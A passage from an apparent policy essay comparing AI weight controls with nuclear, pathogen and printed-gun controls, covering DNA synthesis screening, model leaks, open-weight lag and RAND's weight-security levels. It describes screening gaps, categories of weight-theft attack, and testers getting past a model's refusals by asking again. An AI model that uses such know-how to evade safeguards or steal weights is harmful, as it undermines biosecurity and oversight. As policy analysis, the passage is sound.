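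The scarcity of fissile material explains much more than the secrecy of designs about why all nine nuclear powers are states. Smugglers had warhead designs on their computers by 2004, yet no private group has built a nuclear weapon. Looking back on the experiment, Selden thought that a terrorist group with ample money and technical skill could build one, but that it would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. No such group has the reactor or enrichment plant to make either, so it would have to steal the material or find a supplier.

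The fourth premise is therefore too simple. Nonproliferation has depended heavily on governments deciding not to build weapons they could have built, which weakens the case that AI controls are hopeless. But fewer than 200 governments had to make that decision, and each had allies, trade and territory to lose. The difficulty of getting fissile material kept everyone else out. With an open-weight model, everyone who has the hardware to run it has to decide not to misuse it.

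## Pathogens and printed guns: physical things made from files

Nuclear inspectors can look for stolen uranium by checking whether any is missing. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, so a stolen sample can be copied, much like a stolen file. Since 2013, people have also been able to download a file and print a gun from it. In both cases, governments have moved towards controlling the companies and machines that turn files into objects.

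### Goods that copy themselves

A bacterium multiplies by dividing in two, so 30 doublings turn one cell into about a billion. The size of a theft therefore hardly matters, because a thief who takes a thousandth as much as another needs only ten more doublings to have the same amount. The owner's culture can also grow back, so weighing it before and after the theft might show no loss.

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, causing 22 infections and five deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask, had sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not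 enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, an audit of the flask would not have caught Ivins, because his job gave him access to it and he needed only a trace to grow more spores.

Pathogens are still harder to copy than files. Growing one takes a laboratory and some skill, and a culture can die or mutate.

### What the Select Agent Program controls

The United States regulates the most dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments jointly run. Congress first regulated transfers in 1996, after a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post. After the anthrax letters, it extended the rules to possession and use. The programme now covers about sixty bacteria, viruses and toxins.

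Since regulators can learn so little from quantity, the programme controls places, people and transfers. A laboratory must register and accept inspections before it can hold a listed pathogen. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. A laboratory can send a sample only to another registered laboratory, with advance approval, and must report any theft, loss or release. Laboratories do keep inventories, but these record which vials they have and who has handled them.

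The programme sets quantity limits for toxins such as ricin, which are chemicals and don't reproduce. Researchers can hold a small amount of toxin without registering, but they must register to hold any amount of a living pathogen on the list.

These controls depend on laboratories knowing what they have. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad for years. The senders believed they had killed the bacteria, so counting the vials would not have revealed the mistake. The same article says authorities found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, and that border agents have no standard procedure for identifying the biological material they seize.

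### When the genome is public

Smallpox is the most closely guarded pathogen. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo in Russia, officially hold the virus. WHO rules forbid any other laboratory to have more than 20% of its DNA. But scientists published the genome in the 1990s, and anyone can download all of it. The genome is about 186,000 letters long, and the file is roughly one eight-millionth the size of Kimi K3.

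A company that makes DNA to order can turn a genetic sequence stored in a file back into molecules. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), warns that open sequence data and better synthesis together could let people with no legitimate purpose obtain dangerous sequences.

David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta did this with a whole virus. They reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that isn't known to be dangerous to people, using its published sequence and DNA bought by mail order. They needed no sample of the virus. A drug company that wanted to develop a vaccine paid for the work. Two journals turned the paper down before PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

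Critics said that the paper would help anyone who wanted to make smallpox and that the vaccine didn't justify the risk. Evans replied that scientists had already made other viruses this way and that people needed to accept that smallpox was within reach. A WHO committee reported that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or much money or time. The team had years of experience with poxviruses, though, so its success doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. Someone who makes the virus from ordered DNA doesn't need a sample from the two guarded smallpox laboratories, but a DNA supplier can stop them by refusing the order.

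Governments could try to control the text instead. The US tried this in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. In December a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details. But flu researchers and health officials had good reason to want the details, and nobody found a workable way to send them only to the right people.

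The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts. It was unanimous about Kawaoka's paper and split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence, which it granted. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer. The US government began reviewing experiments of this kind before funding them. It could refuse to fund a laboratory much more easily than it could decide who read a paper.

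### How suppliers screen DNA orders

To screen an order, a DNA supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this process from the point of view of an executive at a DNA supplier. Many suppliers follow a common protocol, but no one enforces it. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

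One careless supplier can undo the work of the others. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that by 2030 nine in ten suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the industry meets that goal, someone who sends a dangerous order to one supplier at random has a 10% chance of getting it through. If a refusal has no consequences and the person can keep trying, the chance rises to 41% over five suppliers and 88% over twenty. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 10%. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters about as much as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it hard for outsiders to find out which suppliers are lax.

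Suppliers are spread across many countries. About 34% are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which suggests putting screening on the agenda for US-China government talks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

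The software also has gaps. It works best on sequences that resemble something in the database, and a study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests. The study did not show that these proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that the software's makers had already shipped fixes when the study appeared. They could do this because suppliers run the software on their own computers and can update it, whereas nobody can update the copies of a genome that other people have downloaded.

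### The law on screening in late 2026

American policy has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding rule that came from an executive order by President Biden. The rule, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates to April 2024, required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

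The new policy, NSTM-6, is stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main requirements. Grant holders may buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The 2024 rule had started with a minimum of 200, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

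It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The biggest gap is that the policy applies only to people who take federal research money, so private laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*, gives further objections from two American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could use several suppliers to order fragments too short for screening, then join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy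 encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require them to.

A future president could also withdraw NSTM-6, as Trump did with its predecessor. Only Congress can make screening a lasting duty for everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to do so, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither this bill nor one in the House had become law by mid-November.

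### Gun files and gun kits

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether arms export rules covered them, since foreigners could download them too. The group complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

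Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the order violated its right to free speech. A district court and then an appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case went on. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked that part of the deal. The Commerce Department took over the rules in 2020 and now requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. Throughout, anyone who wanted the 2013 files could find them elsewhere.

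Federal regulators had more success with objects. By the early 2020s, companies were selling kits of gun parts that buyers could assemble within minutes using common hand tools (Langholz, *Garland v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The finished guns had no serial numbers, so police could not trace them. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats many of these kits as firearms. Their sellers must have a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and put serial numbers on the guns (Network for Public Health Law, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*).

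The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The challengers had claimed that it went beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Act covers "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers" (quoted in the ABA Journal). The frame or receiver is the central part of a gun, and the Act regulates it like a whole weapon. The decision was narrow, because the Court asked only whether the rule could lawfully apply to anything at all and left particular products for later cases (Halbrook, *Supreme Court Decides VanDerStok*, 2025). Kits that take special tools or expertise to assemble may fall outside the rule.

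The rule works on companies that sell kits, because they have customers, payment records and a licence they could lose. It does little to stop a person who downloads a file and prints a gun at home for private use. Federal law generally allows this without a licence or a serial number, and an ordinary 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars. Designers have also adapted to controls on parts. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun whose files appeared in 2020, avoids the parts that European laws restrict, and rebels in Myanmar have used it.

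### When the machine is cheap

Governments found it easier to regulate suppliers of DNA and guns than to get the files back. This works while there are few suppliers and customers can't easily do without them. Someone with a 3D printer doesn't need a gun supplier, and people could stop needing DNA suppliers if benchtop synthesisers become cheap and common. NSTM-6 is meant to address this in advance by having the check built into each new machine. That is easier with a DNA synthesiser than with a 3D printer, because a printer has many ordinary uses and its owner may be able to replace its software.

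How often the user needs the machine also matters. Someone who obtains a pathogen through one order that screening missed can grow more without going back to a DNA supplier, so a single failure may be permanent. But a gun maker needs the printer for every gun. AI weights are closer to the gun file, because the user needs accelerators every time they run the model.

Whether that helps depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that controls modelled on nuclear safeguards are already insufficient because models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are cheap to train and easy to run on local hardware. That is true of models small enough for an ordinary computer, but less clearly true of Kimi K3, which GrEarl could shrink but not run.

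## Knowing that something can be done

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still help its rivals by announcing the model, because they learn that such a model can be built. Several scientists in the 1940s thought the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. If the same is true of AI, even perfect security for a model's weights would give its developer only a short lead.

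### The one secret of the bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists on the American bomb project, led by the Chicago physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War. The *Franck Report* (1945) argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, whatever the United States tried to conceal. The scientists expected an arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

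The group thought that if the United States did not reveal the bomb, its rivals would join the race reluctantly and "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". That was a reason to wait, especially for anyone who doubted that governments would agree on international control. The scientists also gave the argument against waiting, which was that other governments might already know something of the project, in which case silence would gain little time and cause more mistrust.

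The mathematician Norbert Wiener put the claim more strongly a few years later in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a book he published in 1950 and later revised. He wrote that the one secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. He compared scientists to codebreakers, who gain most from knowing that a message is not gibberish. In his view, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He thought that others who knew a bomb was possible could repeat the work in a few years, anywhere in the world.

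Wiener gave no evidence for the figure of 50%. He did describe three wartime projects that lost six months to a year because secrecy kept them apart and each had to solve the same kind of equation separately. This suggests that competent people rediscover secrets. But nobody had told those teams that a solution existed, so the episode doesn't show how much faster people would work if they knew that somebody had succeeded.

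A better example comes from Farm Hall, a bugged country house where the British were holding ten German scientists. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first doubted the news and told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. About a week later, with only press and radio reports to work from, he gave the others a lecture with a far smaller and much more accurate estimate. Learning that the bomb worked had led him to find and correct his mistake, but it brought him no closer to having the uranium.

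### What the Smyth Report gave away

A government that knows a bomb works still has to find out which way of making the fissile material will succeed and how to build the plant. The Smyth Report, the official history that the US government released on 12 August 1945, helped much more with choosing a method than with building the plant. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the secret laboratories and production sites and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions.

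Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to limit what his former staff could say. As Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Groves's side removed the work on weapon design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but left in the basic nuclear physics. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, the site that made plutonium, although it had used a fifth of the project's resources.

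Groves worried less about the outline, including which production methods had worked, because he thought people could learn it from newspapers. Critics such as the physicist Leo Szilard thought a rival needed the outline most, since anyone who started in the right direction would discover the details along the way. Soviet officials had the book translated at once. The Russian version contained a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Americans had cut that sentence from their second edition, so the Soviet readers had evidently compared the two editions.

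Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar during the war and not on the bomb, soon showed how much outsiders could add to the Smyth Report. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how they combined the report with prewar physics papers to write a textbook. One chapter explained implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core from all sides. The Nagasaki bomb worked this way, and the idea remained classified until 1951.

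The censors could not ask the group to delete the passage on implosion without confirming that it was right. They eventually got the section removed, but only after telling the authors that the War Department objected to it. A naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, suspected that the group had picked up hints by talking to former staff. If so, the textbook is weaker evidence of what people can deduce from published sources alone.

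The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named these dangers in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genome, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, and Bostrom gives the mere demonstration of a nuclear bomb as an example. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the importance of information that was already public.

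| What an outsider learns | Nuclear example | AI example | Type of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can be done | News of Hiroshima | A public demonstration of a hosted model | Idea |
| Which method works | The Smyth Report's outline | A paper naming the training method | Idea |
| How to do it in detail | A warhead blueprint | Training code, settings and data | Data |

### Why an announcement changes a decision

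Proof that something can be done matters because funders have to decide whether to pay for a project before they know whether it will succeed. Suppose a project would be worth 10 if it succeeded and costs 3 either way. If p is the chance of success, its expected value is 10p − 3. At p = 20% this is −1, so a sensible funder refuses. If a rival's announcement makes success certain, the expected value rises to +7. The project is worth funding at any p above 30%, so even an ambiguous demonstration could be enough to justify it.

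Knowing which method works has a value separate from knowing that something can be done. Suppose success is worth 10 and there are four equally promising methods, only one of which works, and each costs 3 to try. A team that tries them one at a time will need 2.5 attempts on average, at a cost of 7.5, for an expected gain of 2.5. A team in a hurry might try all four at once, spend 12 and lose 2. A team that already knows which method works spends 3 and gains 7. The wartime American project was in a hurry, and built plants for several methods of making fissile material at the same time.

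An announcement does less for a team that lacks the means. If everyone knows a project is possible but the team has only a 25% chance of succeeding, the expected value is −0.5 and the team should still stay out. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, for example, has been in commercial use for years and remains very hard to reproduce.

The same reasoning applies to whoever is in the lead. Bostrom points out that a country with much stronger conventional forces than anyone else might harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb, because its enemies would eventually benefit from its success. The Franck group's case for delay was similar. The argument works only if nobody else is about to make the discovery.

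### Szilard's silence and Flerov's inference

Szilard had tried to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, he asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish experiments on whether splitting released the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. The plan required every group working on the question to stay silent, and it failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in March. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produced, and scientists in both Germany and Britain then alerted their governments.

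Szilard had more success with a narrower secret. In 1940 physicists at Columbia University found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them, and Szilard pressed them to withhold the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite, but his sample probably contained impurities, and he concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the Germans also considered what pure graphite would cost. Bothe already knew about fission and chain reactions, but he did not know that pure graphite would work.

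American journals were holding back papers on fission by early 1942, when Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make in 1940. He found no response, and the best-known American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject. Flerov concluded from this that the United States was working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

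Bostrom warns of this kind of inference, in which an adversary notices an attempt to hide an idea and decides that it must be valuable. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, however. Soviet spies had obtained a secret British study of the bomb in 1941, and the government restarted its uranium research in September 1942, when it had both the study and the letter. Flerov could also infer only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, not that they would succeed, which no one could know until 1945.

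### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which matches the Franck group's forecast. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, but Soviet scientists also had a guide to the methods in the Smyth Report and design details from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. It is therefore impossible to tell from the date of the test alone how much each source contributed.

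The clearest effect of Hiroshima was on Soviet priorities. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers over the Soviet bomb project. He had known about the American work for years but had spent less on a Soviet bomb before the attack. The attack also showed what the weapon could do to a city and to the balance of power, so he was reacting to more than proof that it worked.

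Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In 1951 it tested a design of its own that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American bomb, which suggests that its physicists could have built a bomb without Fuchs. But they needed uranium, and a shortage of it delayed their first large reactor.

### Why France took eight years

The hydrogen bomb provides clearer evidence. The United States exploded a full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, so every country that tested one later knew it was possible. The table shows the time between each country's first fission test and its first test of a two-stage thermonuclear design, the type that became standard.

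| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

France took longer to develop a hydrogen bomb than the United States, which had no example to follow, and about three times as long as China. Its physicists lacked the method. In a two-stage weapon, X-rays from a fission explosion compress a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignites. American scientists had found this idea in 1951 and kept it secret. According to later accounts by French participants, Michel Carayol worked it out in April 1967, but his colleagues did not act on it until that autumn,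 when a senior British weapons scientist let them know which approach was right. France tested its bomb less than a year later.

Other things held France back. It had put its early effort into fission weapons that aircraft could carry, and its plant for highly enriched uranium was not fully running until 1967. Still, Carayol's colleagues already had the answer and did not recognise it until someone confirmed it. Learning that a particular method worked helped them more than fifteen years of knowing that some method did.

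### How GPT-3 spread

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release its weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces what other developers did next. Google's sister company DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself, came out 23 months after the paper.

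| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips and published tools account for part of the drop in cost. The follower also ran far fewer experiments, though trial and error still made up most of its computing costs.

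Proof of possibility mostly helped organisations that already had the resources to act on it. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had lacked the insight that models like this were useful and improved predictably with size. Both companies already had the chips, data and engineers. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Other organisations mainly lacked computing power and, after that, engineering skill. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built such a model alone in the two years after the paper.

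The history of GPT-3 also illustrates Bostrom's attention hazard. The GPT-3 paper drew little public notice in May. Interest rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted examples of the model writing computer code, although these added little to what a specialist could learn from the paper. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of published methods, because OpenAI had described the model's design and, in an earlier paper, how performance rose with size. Copying GPT-3's outputs is unlikely to explain the imitators' speed, since developers could train such models on ordinary text from the web.

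### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training strengthens whatever leads to good ones. It also published charts showing that results improved with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

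DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after the release of o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper on the method. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and programming. Moonshot AI presented a reasoning model on the same day.

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly what it was. That probably encouraged them to spend more on it, but four months is too short for a company to have started from nothing. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had a strong base model to apply it to. Nobody outside the company knows how far its work had progressed by September.

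OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its web data might contain some. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, using automatic checks of its answers and no worked examples. The main advance therefore did not require copied reasoning, though text from other models may have improved the base model. Once DeepSeek published its method, outsiders could follow it instead of guessing. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30 in computing.

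### When the weights come with the news

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gave outsiders much more than OpenAI had given them with o1. They learned that an open-weight model of its size was practical, and they also got an outline of its design and the weights. A competitor that builds a similar model could have learned from any of these, so a fast imitation of Kimi K3 would be weak evidence about the effect of the announcement.

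Once the weights are public, most people don't need to know how Moonshot trained the model, because they can run or alter it, as GrEarl did. A rival that wants to train its own successor still needs accelerators and engineers, and a shortage of these held back most groups that wanted to imitate GPT-3.

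## How AI models get out: release, theft and imitation

OpenAI's rivals learned from o1 what kind of model to build, but they still had to build it. Someone who obtains the finished weights can skip that work, and someone who trains a model on another model's answers can skip part of it. The second premise of the argument against AI controls is that copies will reach people the developer did not choose. Some developers publish their weights, which makes them available to anyone. For other models, the premise depends on how well developers protect the weights.

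### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests the largest was competitive with the best models of the time. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. At 16 bits per parameter they took up about 235 GB, which takes about five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s.

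The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-sharing website GitHub removed a program that fetched the files, but other people kept sharing the files. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

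In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) reported at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The arguable second case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

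Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so neither case is good evidence that a hosted model would leak as easily.

### How far published models trail

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish their models' weights. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But the company says Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two advanced hosted models, at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

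Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time, by finding the earlier closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that performed about as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The uncertainty for any one model is large. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

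In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks have no defenders.

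Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates.

| Published | Source | What the test measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
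| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much for the table to show that the gap is growing. AISI's measurements suggest it is shrinking, since AISI had found a longer lag, of 6 to 10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warns against projecting the result forward. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and open-weight developers may take longer to match them. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Closed models were improving so fast that a lag of a few months could still leave a significant difference.

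All of these estimates count from release dates. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling access, so the gap between what a closed laboratory has and what the public can download is probably longer than estimated.

What the trailing model can do also matters more than a short lag. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. DeepSeek V4-Pro's built-in safeguards did little to slow AISI's testers, who got past its occasional refusals by asking again. Running the model through the simulated network attack cost about $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

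Perfect security at one laboratory therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year, if other developers keep catching up and publishing their weights. They could stop publishing, and then theft would be the only way to get the weights.

### What it takes to guard the weights

RAND based its 2024 report on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It points out that model weights are large, which makes their theft easier to notice or prevent.

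An intruder who limited the transfer to 10 Mbit/s to avoid notice would need two weeks to copy a file as large as Kimi K3, and almost five months at 1 Mbit/s. Most staff and customers don't need to read the weights, so a company can keep them behind an interface that answers questions but offers no way to copy the file. Know-how is harder to protect, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), because a person can pass on some of it in a brief conversation.

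Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, gives its count of attack methods as 38. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw that the company has not fixed
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that decides who has access
- finding a way around the main defences altogether
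- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing weights from a model's outputs
- reaching data or networks by less obvious means, such as picking up signals that equipment gives off
- getting physical access to the machines
- tampering with hardware or software before the company installs it
- bribing, threatening or planting staff

RAND then defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. The table lists how much RAND assumes those attackers would spend on one operation.

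| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Assumed effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
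| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL2 is roughly what a well-run technology company already does. At SL3, a company keeps fewer copies of the model and lets fewer people access them. The top levels require isolated networks and specially secured hardware, and RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 while serving customers online. The ratings behind the levels are averages of expert opinion, and some of the experts disagreed strongly. Nobody has tested the levels against real break-ins.

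Companies publish little about which level they meet. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had strengthened its protections against theft by most criminal groups, but it excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders from that aim, which puts the aim near SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, which doesn't mean the company meets them. In July 2026, RAND wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the sort of measures its lower levels require.

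According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told a congressional hearing that American companies could not protect their weights if the CCP decided to steal them. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to five American companies to ask about their security and any known attempts to steal weights. The companies did not immediately comment, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

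### What thieves have taken so far

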